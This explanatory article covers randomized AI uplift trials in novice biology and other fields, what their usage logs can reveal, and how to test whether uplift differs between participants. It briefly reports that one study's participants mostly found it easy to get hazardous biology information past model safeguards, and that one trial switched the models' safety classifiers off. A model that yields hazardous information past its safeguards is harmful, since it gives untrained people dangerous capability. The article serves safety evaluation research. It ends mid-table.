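# How participants' use of an AI model explains differences in uplift, and what usage data can and cannot show

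## Uplift trials and the usage data they record

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model changes what people can do. Researchers randomly choose which participants get the model, give everyone the same tasks and compare the results. Medical researchers have tested drugs this way for decades. In the past few years, researchers have run uplift trials with programmers, students and people new to laboratory biology. Most of these trials tested large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

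Governments and AI companies follow the biology trials closely because they want to know whether a model could enable an untrained person to do dangerous work. Testing the model alone, without a participant, cannot settle this. Even if the model outscores experts on written tests, a novice may still ask it the wrong question, overlook a mistake in its reply or fail in the lab.

Many trials record how participants worked with the model as well as their results. These usage data include chat logs, timings, screen recordings and questionnaire answers. Researchers use them to study why some participants gain from a model and others do not, which they cannot learn by comparing averages.

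### How a trial measures uplift

The simplest trial has two groups, or arms. The AI arm has access to the model and the control arm does not, though controls usually keep the internet, since people without a chatbot would still search the web. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in experience, motivation and unmeasured traits. If the AI arm then does better by more than chance would explain, access to the model is the likely reason.

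Uplift is the change in a person's performance that access causes. Write Y(1) for the result a participant would get with the model and Y(0) for the result the same participant would get without it. That person's uplift is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both halves, because someone who has spent weeks learning a task with a model cannot go back and learn it for the first time without one. A trial can estimate the average, though:

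average uplift = mean result in the AI arm − mean result in the control arm

When the outcome is pass or fail, each arm's mean is its success rate. Researchers often also report the ratio of the two rates, called the risk ratio. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means the AI arm succeeded twice as often.

The comparison groups participants by the arm they were assigned to, so a person in the AI arm who never opens the model still counts toward that arm's average. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of 33 standards that nobody has yet piloted, recommends this as the main analysis and treats the effect on people who used the model as a separate quantity. The two can differ considerably, and only the first relies solely on random assignment. The same paper documents that "uplift" has no settled meaning. RAND, a research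 institute, applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful uses, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The word also suggests a gain, but the change in a trial can be zero or negative.

### An eight-week trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest and longest trial of AI help for novices in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Four in five of the 153 participants were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, though half came from biological subjects.

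Before they were assigned to an arm, all participants took a four-hour course in using language models. It covered writing good requests, having a model process documents and images, and guarding against hallucinations, which are false statements in a model's output that read as fact. It used no examples from the study. Because the controls also took the course, it cannot explain a difference between the arms, but the AI arm did start better prepared than someone using a chatbot for the first time.

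An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. The control arm could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post. Firewalls blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. They also blocked email and messaging, which participants could have used to ask other people for help. The AI arm had the same internet access plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with the safety classifiers (filters meant to stop hazardous answers) switched off. The study added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. Participants worked only during sessions, on laptops and phones that the study supplied.

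Participants attempted five tasks: a pipetting warm-up, three core tasks and a measurement task. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which arm had produced them. Hong and colleagues preregistered success in all three core tasks as the primary outcome. The table shows the rounded success rates that Active Site published and the risk ratios from the paper.

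| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

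On the primary outcome, 4 of 77 people in the AI arm succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the control arm (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the estimate is imprecise. The interval runs from a quarter of the controls' success rate to more than two and a half times that rate, so the result rules out little except a very large benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 40.4% with the model and 18.8% without it.

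Cell culture shows the clearest sign of a benefit, with 68.8% in the AI arm and 55.3% in the arm without AI. If access made no difference, a gap this large in the AI arm's favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap widens to 79.7% against 62.5%. However, attendance is a post-treatment variable, meaning it was measured after random assignment and may have been affected by it, so people who stayed with a model's help may differ from those who stayed without it. Each arm had 64 of these people, which reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

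Hong and colleagues also broke the four tasks after the warm-up into smaller steps. The AI arm was ahead on 21 of 22 steps (Active Site's plain-language account gives 16 of 17). Pooling the tasks in a statistical model gives an estimated benefit of a factor of 1.42 on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that mid-2025 AI models gave a modest benefit on average, but they may have given none.

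### Messages, tokens and hours

The simplest record of use is a count of messages, the inputs a participant sends to the model (papers also call them "prompts" or "queries"). Hong and colleagues used scripts to count the user's entries in the chats. A message count shows how often someone used the model but very little about how much they asked of it, because a pasted page of notes and a one-word "thanks" each count once. A skilled user who sets out the whole problem in one message has a lower count than a confused user who needs ten attempts to get the same answer.

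Language models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments often shorter than a word. Long exchanges use more tokens than short ones, but in most chats the model writes far more than the person does, so the total partly measures how wordy the model is. Participants in the laboratory trial chose freely among three companies' models, so two people with identical questions could finish with quite different totals. The companies also divide text into tokens differently, and GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended, so a token in August did not necessarily represent the same amount of help as a token in June. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against using token counts to measure human performance, because a model can raise them without any improvement in the person's skill. The same objection applies to using them to measure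 effort or engagement.

A smaller problem is that usage data can omit or misrepresent participants who leave early. The chart of tokens per participant in Hong and colleagues covers 75 people, because two of the 77 left within 48 hours without opening the tools, but the trial's main result includes those two as failures in the AI arm. Totals over the whole period also grow with attendance, so a participant who drops out in week three looks like a light user however much they used the tools before then. An average per session, which the paper uses in its own usage analysis, avoids that problem.

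Time seems a more natural measure, and software can record it without asking participants. Hong and colleagues used a monitoring program and a browser extension to log which applications and websites were active and for how long. But a window can stay open without the participant's attention. If someone at a laboratory bench leaves a chat on the screen for half an hour while working with both hands, the log shows thirty minutes of use. It shows only two minutes for a participant who quickly copies the model's instructions into a notebook and follows them all afternoon. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends separating active from idle time and tracking the mouse and keyboard. This helps identify windows left open, but someone closely reading a long answer may also be counted as idle.

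Total messages, tokens and hours also do not show which task a participant was working on. Participants in the laboratory trial could work on several tasks in parallel, so Hong and colleagues treat the time to complete a task as a sign of overall efficiency rather than speed on that task. Suppose a participant sends 300 messages about cloning, where she is stuck, and ten about cell culture, where she succeeds. Comparing her total with her cell-culture result would make her look like a heavy user who did well, although the model had little to do with her success. The paper's test of usage could mislead in this way because it compares tokens per session with success in cell culture alone. Sorting the messages by task would fix this, but it requires going through the text of the chats.

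### Images, searches and use outside the log

Image uploads matter in a laboratory because a participant can photograph a dish and ask whether it looks right. A count of uploads indicates whether participants used that ability, but it does not distinguish a photograph of cells from a screenshot of an error message. The count in the laboratory trial was also incomplete. Hong and colleagues could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude, which accounted for 25.7% of all tokens, because the Claude data came without a way to export files. Someone who sent every photograph to Claude is therefore counted as never having uploaded an image. The paper's figure of 40% of participants who never uploaded an image is the share who uploaded none to OpenAI's or Google's models.

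The usage data in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) have a different gap. The trial gave novices written and coding problems in biology, on a platform that automatically logged every query except those to Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a long report on request. Participants had to export and submit these reports themselves. They used Deep Research in 37.5% of the tasks done with AI access, so the automatic log is incomplete for those tasks. Because one Deep Research request can replace dozens of ordinary messages, a participant who relied on it heavily would appear in the log to have hardly used AI.

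Search histories cover the research that participants do outside the model. Unlike chat logs, they exist for both arms, so they help show what the model replaced. Counting searches has the same fault as counting messages, since one search may lead to a forty-minute video and another to a page that the participant closes at once. Some models also search the web for the user, and those searches may not appear in the participant's own history.

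These logs record only AI use on the study's own equipment. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot rule out AI use off their platform, but argue that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they were hourly staff with no performance bonus. Hong and colleagues asked their 76 controls about AI use at the end of the study. Of these, 65 said they had never used an AI tool during the study, four admitted to some use and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four did not change any conclusion. Unrecorded AI use among controls would usually make uplift look smaller than it is, because the comparison group would have had some of the same help.

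### Recordings, transcripts and participants' own accounts

Screen recordings show the order of events, which counts leave out. For example, they can show a participant reading a reply, checking it in a search engine, and then pasting part of it into an answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends them both for confirming that people used what their arm allowed and for working out how the model affected results. However, recordings don't show what the person took in, and in a laboratory much of the work happens away from the screen. Analysing them also takes a lot of work. Recording every session of the AI arm in the eight-week trial would have produced up to 12,000 hours of video to label.

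Transcripts, the full text of the chats, are the most detailed record of what participants asked and what the model answered. A researcher can sort them by task and check the replies for errors. But the outcome depends on how participants used the replies, which transcripts don't show. A participant may have missed a correct instruction or disbelieved a wrong one. To find out, the researcher has to link the chat to a later action, such as ordering materials or submitting an answer.

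Zhang and colleagues asked participants to submit their best guess every 30 minutes, with a confidence score from 1 to 100, so it is possible to see when in the work an answer improved. Participants ran their own timers and paused them for breaks, so the intervals may not be exact. They also stopped once they felt they were making no progress, so the average at a late checkpoint covers only those still working, who may be the most persistent, the slowest, or both. Having to commit to a guess early may also change how a person continues.

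Surveys can record what logs do not, such as what people believed, how hard they found the work, and what they did on their own phones. Their familiar weaknesses include faulty memory and participants' reluctance to admit to breaking rules. Timing can also be a problem. In the laboratory trial, participants completed the baseline surveys in the fifth session and the reasoning test at the end of the study, so Hong and colleagues measured some of what they treat as starting traits after participants had already worked under their assigned conditions.

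Free-text answers need particular care because someone has to turn them into numbers. Zhang and colleagues used language models, among other tools, to label participants' written reflections. They state in their abstract that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting hazardous information past the models' safeguards, but this figure is everyone except the 10.4% who mentioned such difficulty. The suggested questions for the reflections ask when the model was unhelpful or frustrating, and none asks about safeguards, so participants who didn't raise the subject were counted as having little difficulty. Some of the labels also look unreliable. The label for a model's refusal to answer was applied to 24.7% of participants with AI access and to 22.1% of those without it, who had no model that could refuse. Some participants alternated between the two conditions and may have been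 recalling earlier tasks, or the label may cover more than its name suggests, but it should not be taken at face value. The reflections were also about 38 words longer with AI access, and the researchers suspect that participants often pasted in the model's own text. If so, an analysis of the reflections partly describes the model's writing.

### What the records are for

Researchers collect usage data, despite their faults, to try to find out which participants succeeded because of the model and what they did with it that the others did not. In the AI arm of the cell-culture trial, 53 people succeeded and 24 did not, with the same choice of models on the same kind of laptop. At the control arm's success rate, about 43 of those 77 would have succeeded without any model. That leaves roughly ten extra successes to attribute to access, but the results do not show which participants these were.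 A moderator may explain who benefited. This is a trait fixed before the trial, such as experience, with which the size of uplift varies. The explanation may also be a mediator, which is something that access changed and that in turn changed the outcome, such as how soon a participant made a first attempt.

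## Whether uplift differs between participants at all

Looking for a moderator makes sense only if some participants gain more from the model than others. Wide variation in participants' results does not show that their gains differ. On the cell-culture task, 42 people in the control arm succeeded and 34 failed without any model, so much of the variation in the AI arm would probably have occurred anyway.

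The spread of participants' scores does not show whether uplift differs between them. Suppose four people would score 40, 55, 70 and 85 without a model. If the model adds ten points to each score, they get 50, 65, 80 and 95. The best and worst are still 45 points apart, and everyone's uplift is the same. If the model instead raises the two lower scores and lowers the two higher ones, the four might get 85, 70, 55 and 40. The average and the spread are then the same as without the model, but individual uplift ranges from +45 to −45.

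Comparing the spread of scores in the two arms can sometimes show that uplift differs between participants. If a model adds the same amount to everyone's score, the scores in the AI arm are a shifted copy of those in the control arm, with the same spread. If the spreads differ by more than chance would explain, uplift differs between people. If the spreads are equal, uplift may still differ, as the second example shows. The method doesn't work for pass-or-fail outcomes, because the success rate alone determines their spread.

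### Two potential outcomes for each participant

Each participant has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the model and Y(0) without it, and a trial reveals only one of them. When the outcome is pass or fail, there are four kinds of participant. Some would pass either way, and some would fail either way. The model helps those who would pass only with it and harms those who would pass only without it.

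Write *a* for the share who always succeed, *h* for the share helped, *m* for the share harmed and *n* for the share who never succeed. The successes in the AI arm are the people who always succeed plus those the model helped. The successes in the control arm are the people who always succeed plus those the model would have harmed. For cell culture, this gives:

a + h = 68.8%

a + m = 55.3%

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels *a* and leaves h − m = 13.6 percentage points. (Hong and colleagues calculate this from the counts; the rounded rates give 13.5.) The average uplift is therefore the share helped minus the share harmed.

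The four shares must also add up to 100%, but that makes only three equations for four unknowns. The best anyone can do is to write the other shares in terms of *m*:

a = 55.3% − m

h = 13.6% + m

n = 31.2% − m

No share can be negative, so the last line means *m* is at most 31.2%. The share harmed can range from 0 to 31.2%, and the share helped from 13.6% to 44.7%. The table shows both extremes and a case in between, in which a person's result without the model does not help predict their result with it.

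| Share of participants | Model harms nobody | Results with and without the model unrelated | Model harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 55.3% | 38.0% | 24.1% |
| Helped | 13.6% | 30.8% | 44.7% |
| Harmed | 0% | 17.2% | 31.2% |
| Fail either way | 31.2% | 13.9% | 0% |

All three columns produce the success rates that Hong and colleagues observed, so the roughly ten extra successes in the AI arm are a net figure. The model may have helped ten people and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 34 and harmed 24.

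The right-hand column is hard to believe because it requires that everyone who would have failed alone succeeds with the model, while more than half of those who would have succeeded alone fail with it. Skilled people tend to do well under both conditions, so the truth is probably closer to the left-hand column. But the model may still have harmed some participants. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and anyone who trusted those answers could have done worse than with a textbook.

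A larger trial would not narrow these bounds, because we would still see each person's outcome only with the model or only without it. The 13.6-point difference also has sampling error, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 28.1, so the trial does not rule out that the model harmed as many people as it helped.

The bounds are tighter when success is rare. Only 5.2% of the AI arm completed all three core tasks, and that group includes everyone the model helped to do so. The model therefore helped at most 5.2% of participants to complete all three, or about 13% after allowing for sampling error. This upper limit is useful to someone worried about novices completing the whole sequence, and it holds however unevenly the model's help was distributed.

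### Comparing uplift between groups of participants

Researchers usually look for variation in uplift by dividing participants by a trait such as experience and comparing the estimated uplift in each group. Participants within each group were still assigned at random, so each estimate is fair. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 40% to 70% among beginners and from 60% to 65% among experienced people. The uplifts are 30 and 5 percentage points, and the 25-point difference between them is called an interaction.

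A clear interaction with a trait such as experience shows that uplift varies with that trait. The trait may not cause the variation, because researchers did not assign experience at random, and experienced people may also be older or more confident. If there is no interaction, uplift may still vary with something nobody measured.

Hong and colleagues ran these tests on cell culture only, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They measured the model's benefit as an odds ratio. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 53/24, or 2.2, in the AI arm and 42/34, or 1.2, in the control arm, so access multiplied the odds by about 1.8. The table shows how that benefit changes for people one standard deviation higher on each trait. A factor of 1 means no change.

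| Trait | Factor by which the benefit changes (95% interval) | Chance of a result this extreme if the trait made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 (0.34–1.36) | 27% |
| Prior experience with language models | 0.57 (0.28–1.16) | 12% |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39–2.27) | 90% |

None of the three is statistically significant, and Hong and colleagues conclude that they found no subgroup with a substantially different effect. But the intervals are very wide. Taken at face value, the factor of 0.57 would reduce an odds ratio of 1.8 to about 1, so people with more experience of language models than average would have gained almost nothing from access. One might expect the opposite, and the result may well be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a slightly larger benefit for experienced users, or with access halving their odds of success.

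Reasoning is a good example of a trait that predicts success without predicting uplift. Across both arms, each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test went with 1.91 times the odds of success, the strongest relationship of any trait tested. The factor was 1.95 in the control arm and 1.84 in the AI arm. Only the control arm's figure passes the usual 5% threshold, and a careless reader might conclude that reasoning matters less when people have a model. The two figures are almost the same, though, and the direct comparison between them is the 0.94 in the table. (Only 127 people took the reasoning test, which came at the end of the study.)

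The participants were also fairly similar. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, 84% scored ten or less, and the average reasoning score was about 115 on a test where the general average is 100. A trial of novices cannot show whether a model helps a novice more than a trained biologist.

### Why interaction tests need large samples

Suppose N participants divide equally between two arms, and individual results have a standard deviation of σ. Each arm's average comes from N/2 people. The standard error of the average uplift, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

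√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now divide the participants into two equal groups, such as beginners and experienced people. Each group's uplift comes from only half the sample, so its standard error is 2σ/√(N/2). The interaction is the difference between two such estimates, and it takes on the chance error of both:

√2 × 2σ/√(N/2) = 4σ/√N

If participants are split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference in uplift between the groups is twice the standard error of the average uplift. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference as large as the average uplift takes four times as many participants as detecting the average uplift itself. Detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

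In the cell-culture results, the standard error of the average uplift is about 7.8 points, so the standard error for an interaction between two equal halves of the sample is about 15.5 points. To have an 80% chance of passing the usual two-sided 5% test, a true difference between the halves must be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 44 points. One half of the participants would have to gain about 36 points while the other half lost 8, and a smaller difference would probably go undetected.

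The trial was too small to reliably detect even the average uplift. Detecting an average uplift of 13.6 points with the same 80% chance would take about 390 people. Detecting an interaction of 13.6 points would take about 1,560, and one of 6.8 points about 6,250. Unequal groups would require still more people, because the smaller group's estimate is less precise. Biology trials with a few hundred participants are already expensive, so most will be able to detect only very large differences in uplift.

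Researchers can also find differences that are not there. If they test twenty traits that don't affect uplift, on average one will pass the 5% significance threshold by chance. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the three traits before they knew who was in which arm.

Whether uplift differs between participants can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose access multiplies everyone's odds of success by 1.8. A person with a 50% chance of success rises to about 64%, a gain of 14 percentage points, while a person with a 90% chance rises to about 94%, a gain of only four. When weaker participants gain more points than stronger ones, part of the reason may be that the stronger ones had little room to improve.

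### Having each participant work both ways

In a crossover design, each participant does some tasks with the model and some without it, in random order. Participants are compared with themselves, so differences in general skill largely cancel out. This usually makes the estimate of average uplift more precise for the same number of people. It also lets researchers calculate a difference for each person, which a two-arm trial does not allow.

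That difference is still not the person's true uplift, because the two conditions need different tasks, and one task may be harder or the person may have a bad day. Suppose people have a 50% chance of solving any problem, with or without a model, and each does one problem each way. About a quarter will succeed only with the model and appear to have been helped by it, and another quarter will succeed only without it and appear to have been harmed, even though the model didn't change anyone's chance of success.

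Researchers can test whether uplift differs between participants by giving each person many tasks in each condition. They can then estimate how much a person's results vary by luck, and check whether uplift varies between people by more than luck would explain. This works for short written problems but is much less practical for eight weeks of laboratory work.

Crossover designs also assume that work with the model does not affect later work without it. A trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota suggests that it can, according to *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, the researchers' own account in National Law Review. One group used AI to pull together legal sources, then applied them to a client's problem without AI. The control group did both steps without AI. The AI group did better on the second step, apparently because it built on better initial work. In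 a crossover trial, an effect like this would raise scores in the condition without the model and make uplift look too small.

The same trial had a final step in which everyone used AI to revise their own memo. Students with weak memos improved, while students with strong ones often produced worse revisions. Regression to the mean could account for some or all of this pattern. Some memos receive high marks partly because the writer or the grader had a good day, and these tend to score lower on a second grading whatever happens in between, just as memos marked low because of a bad day tend to score higher. The trial had no control group that revised without AI, so it can't show how much of the pattern is due to this effect and how much is uplift or harm from AI.

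### Separating solo ability from ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, take a more statistical approach. They analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI, using item response theory, a method that test designers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its simplest form, the chance that a person solves a problem is

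P(solve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with AI (κ). A person whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding, and the chance rises as ability exceeds difficulty. If AI raised everyone's ability by the same amount, κ would equal θ plus a constant, and people would rank in the same order with AI as they do alone.

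*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reanalyses the idea of human-AI synergy, reports that treating solving problems alone and working with AI as distinct abilities improves expected log predictive density by 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2. This measure scores how well a statistical model predicts answers it has not seen. An improvement of five standard errors is strong evidence that people differ in how well they work with AI, beyond their differences in solving problems alone.

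Hong and colleagues used the same measure to test whether participants differed in skill. The score improved from −362.7 to −309.0 when their analysis let skill across the five laboratory tasks vary by participant. This shows that some people were consistently better than others, but not that some gained more from the AI model, because the analysis lets the effect of access vary only by task.

In Riedl and Weidmann's data, access to GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. They find that people with high ability did best overall but people with lower ability gained the most. Comparing solo scores directly with gains would exaggerate such a pattern, because bad luck on the solo questions lowers a person's score and inflates their apparent gain. Estimating ability and difficulty together reduces this problem, but the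 results then depend on how well the formula describes people's answers.

They also looked for a trait that explains the difference. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* makes the stronger claim that access brings no benefit when theory of mind is zero. The estimate behind this claim is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, which is too wide to show that there was no benefit.

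Handing problems to the model is unlikely to be the whole reason some people gained more than others. If it were, the people who gained most would do well on problems that the model can solve alone and have no particular advantage on the others. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* gives a correlation of 0.80 between people's collaborative performance on the two kinds of problem, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.96. These were reasoning problems, however, and nobody has shown that the same people would gain most in a laboratory.

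### Trials in which experience mattered

The best-known evidence that uplift depends on experience comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (first released in 2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its support agents an AI assistant. According to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), agents resolved 15% more customer issues per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. The summary lists the study with randomised trials, but the company introduced the assistant in stages rather than at random. The comparison therefore assumes that agents who got the assistant early and those who got it late would otherwise have had similar productivity trends.

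The study was better suited than the laboratory trial to finding a moderator. It covered thousands of agents, from new recruits to veterans. Each agent handled many issues, so individual performance was much easier to measure than in the trial, which had one pass-or-fail result per person.

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, complicates the idea that beginners gain most. It followed patent lawyers at American law firms for three months. One group received a specialised AI drafting tool for its daily work and training in how to use it, while the control group kept its usual methods, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the tool and the training. Independent attorneys who did not know who had used AI graded test assignments near the start and again three months later.

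Market Business News reports that 133 lawyers at 11 firms took part and 91 completed the full programme. With AI, draft quality was 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. According to a Korean-language summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than their seniors. So far this matches the customer-support study.

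After 90 days, the lawyers also reviewed a patent application without AI. Senior lawyers from the AI arm scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than senior controls, but there was no average difference among juniors. Juniors had gained more while they had the tool, so which group benefits more depends on whether one measures the assisted draft or the skill that remains afterwards.

The second half of this finding is fragile. Only 24 juniors did the unaided review, and only seven of them were controls. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the juniors' difference is √(1/17 + 1/7), or about 0.45, and a 95% interval extends about 0.9 in each direction. A gain as large as the seniors' would fall well within that interval. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the study's public registration, describes a plan for up to 350 participants,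 with twice as many in the AI arm as in the control arm. The study had far fewer lawyers, so that ratio left very few junior controls. The registration refers to junior and expert lawyers but does not give the seven-year cut-off. Nearly a third of the participants also did not complete the programme, which could distort the comparison if different kinds of lawyer dropped out of each arm.

The juniors' unaided scores were also more spread out in the AI arm than in the control arm, in both directions. If this difference is real, working with the tool improved some juniors' judgment and weakened others', and the effects cancelled out in the average of zero. But seven people give a very poor estimate of how widely scores normally vary. *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Autor's advice to young professionals to "beware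 of the illusion of competence". That advice may be sensible, but supporting it would take a trial with many more juniors.

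## Whether participants who use the model more gain more

If a model's help raises success, participants who use it more may gain more, just as a larger dose of an effective drug usually has a larger effect. Medical researchers call this a dose-response relationship. It is part of the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, since heavy smokers get the disease more often than light smokers. In the eight-week laboratory trial, people in the AI arm could consult the models as often as they liked, and a few hardly did.

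But participants may well send more messages because an experiment has just failed, whereas people don't smoke more because they are about to get cancer. Painkillers are a closer comparison. Patients on the highest doses often report the most pain because doctors give more to people who are suffering, so this correlation doesn't show that painkillers cause pain.

### Use and success in the laboratory trial

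Hong and colleagues report that participants in the AI arm each sent an average of 23 messages a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. The average participant attended 37 sessions, which makes roughly 850 messages in total. Individual totals ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Forty percent of the arm uploaded no images to the OpenAI or Google models.

The researchers then tested whether people who used the models more were more likely to succeed at cell culture. They ran the same test on YouTube searches, which both arms could make. The table shows the odds ratio for success associated with being one standard deviation higher on each measure, where 1 means no link.

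| Measure of use | Participants | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Chance of a result this extreme if there were no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per session | AI arm | 1.39 (0.71–2.73) | 34% |
| Images uploaded | AI arm | 0.95 (0.59–1.52) | 82% |
| YouTube searches | AI arm | 1.08 (0.52–2.30) | 85% |
| YouTube searches | Control arm | 1.62 (0.99–2.67) | 6% |
| YouTube searches | Both arms | 1.45 (0.96–2.18) | 7% |

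None of these links is statistically significant. The best estimate for tokens is that heavier users did somewhat better, and the interval around it is very wide. The data therefore don't support a conclusion as firm as that of Hong and colleagues, who write that participants who used the models more did not perform better, and that this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship".

The table below converts the odds ratios into success rates for light users (one standard deviation below average use) and heavy users (one standard deviation above). It assumes that a participant with average use has the AI arm's overall success rate of 69%.

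| Odds ratio for tokens per session | Light users succeed | Heavy users succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (bottom of the interval) | 76% | 61% |
| 1.39 (best estimate) | 61% | 75% |
| 2.73 (top of the interval) | 45% | 86% |

The data are therefore compatible with heavy users succeeding nearly twice as often as light users, and also with heavy users doing noticeably worse. They rule out only a steeper link between use and success than the one in the bottom row.

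With 24 failures in the arm, the test had little chance of finding a moderate link. The width of the interval implies that the test would have an 80% chance of reaching significance if the true odds ratio were about 2.6. Nonverbal reasoning, the strongest predictor in the trial, had an odds ratio of 1.91. If use had mattered as much, the test would have missed it slightly more than half the time.

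The estimate for tokens, 1.39, is almost the same as the 1.45 for YouTube searches in both arms together, and neither is significant. Yet both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that videos may teach hands-on technique better than text does. The lack of significance is therefore no more reason to doubt that more use of the models helped than to doubt that videos did.

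Wordy models and questions about other tasks add noise to the token counts, which would make a real link look weaker. If only half of the variation in the counts reflected differences in help with cell culture, a true odds ratio of 2.0 per standard deviation would appear as about 1.6 (2.0^√0.5).

The registered analysis plan included the tests of experience and reasoning but not the usage tests. The usage tests found no strong link, but that result calls for as much caution as a strong link would have.

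### How heavy users can gain more and succeed less

This test would not settle the question even in a much larger trial, because it compares how often heavy and light users succeed, not how much the model helped them. Suppose half of the AI arm finds the task difficult and uses the model heavily. Of these participants, 40% succeed, but only 20% would have without the model. The other half finds the task easier and uses the model lightly. Of these, 80% succeed, and 70% would have without it.

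| Half of the AI arm | Use of the model | Success with the model | Success without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the task difficult | Heavy | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Finds the task easier | Light | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Whole arm | | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Heavy users succeed 40% of the time with the model and would succeed 20% of the time without it, a gain of 20 percentage points. Light users gain only 10 points, from 70% to 80%. A researcher with the chat logs and the results would see the 40% and the 80%, and might conclude that heavy use is useless or even harmful. The 20% and 70% would correct this mistake, but the control arm shows only their average of 45%. Its participants had no model to use, so researchers can't tell from logs which of them would have been heavy users.

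This distortion is confounding by need: people in difficulty use the model more, so heavy use is partly a sign of difficulty. The difference in success between heavy and light users has two parts:

difference in success = difference without the model + difference in uplift

In the example, this is −40 = −50 + 10. The logs and results show only the −40, and many pairs of numbers add up to −40.

The two parts can also cancel. Suppose the model raises success from 60% to 75% among heavy users and from 70% to 75% among light users. Both groups then succeed equally often, so a test like the one in the laboratory trial would find no link between use and success, even though heavy users gained 15 points and light users only five. Finding no link therefore does not show that everyone gained equally, even when the estimate is precise.

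The bias can also go the other way, because some people use a model a lot out of keenness, and keen people often do well without help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that participants are more likely to use an AI tool when doing so is easy and enjoyable. Suppose the people who enjoy the model most, and so use it most, would succeed 75% of the time without it and 80% with it, while the rest would go from 40% to 50%. Heavy users would then succeed far more often than the rest, although they gained half as much from the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly warns that people who adopt AI at work may be more motivated to begin with.

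Both biases may have affected the laboratory trial, with some people sending many messages because they were stuck and others because they were enthusiastic. The odds ratio of 1.39 combines these biases with any effect the models had, so it could overstate or understate that effect.

Even if heavy users gained more, that would not show that using the model more increases a person's gain. In the first example, the people who found the task difficult had more room to improve, and they might have gained the same 20 points from half as many messages. The others might have gained nothing from sending more. Advice to use a model more depends on whether extra use would help a particular person, which is a different question from who gains most.

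### Saturation, thresholds and lost time

A simple dose-response relationship assumes that each additional message helps about as much as the last. Help from a model could easily follow another pattern. It could saturate, with the first few messages supplying most of what a person needs, or it could have a threshold, with no improvement until the person has the whole answer. The table shows made-up gains in the chance of success under each pattern.

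| Messages about the task | Steady gain | Saturation | Threshold |
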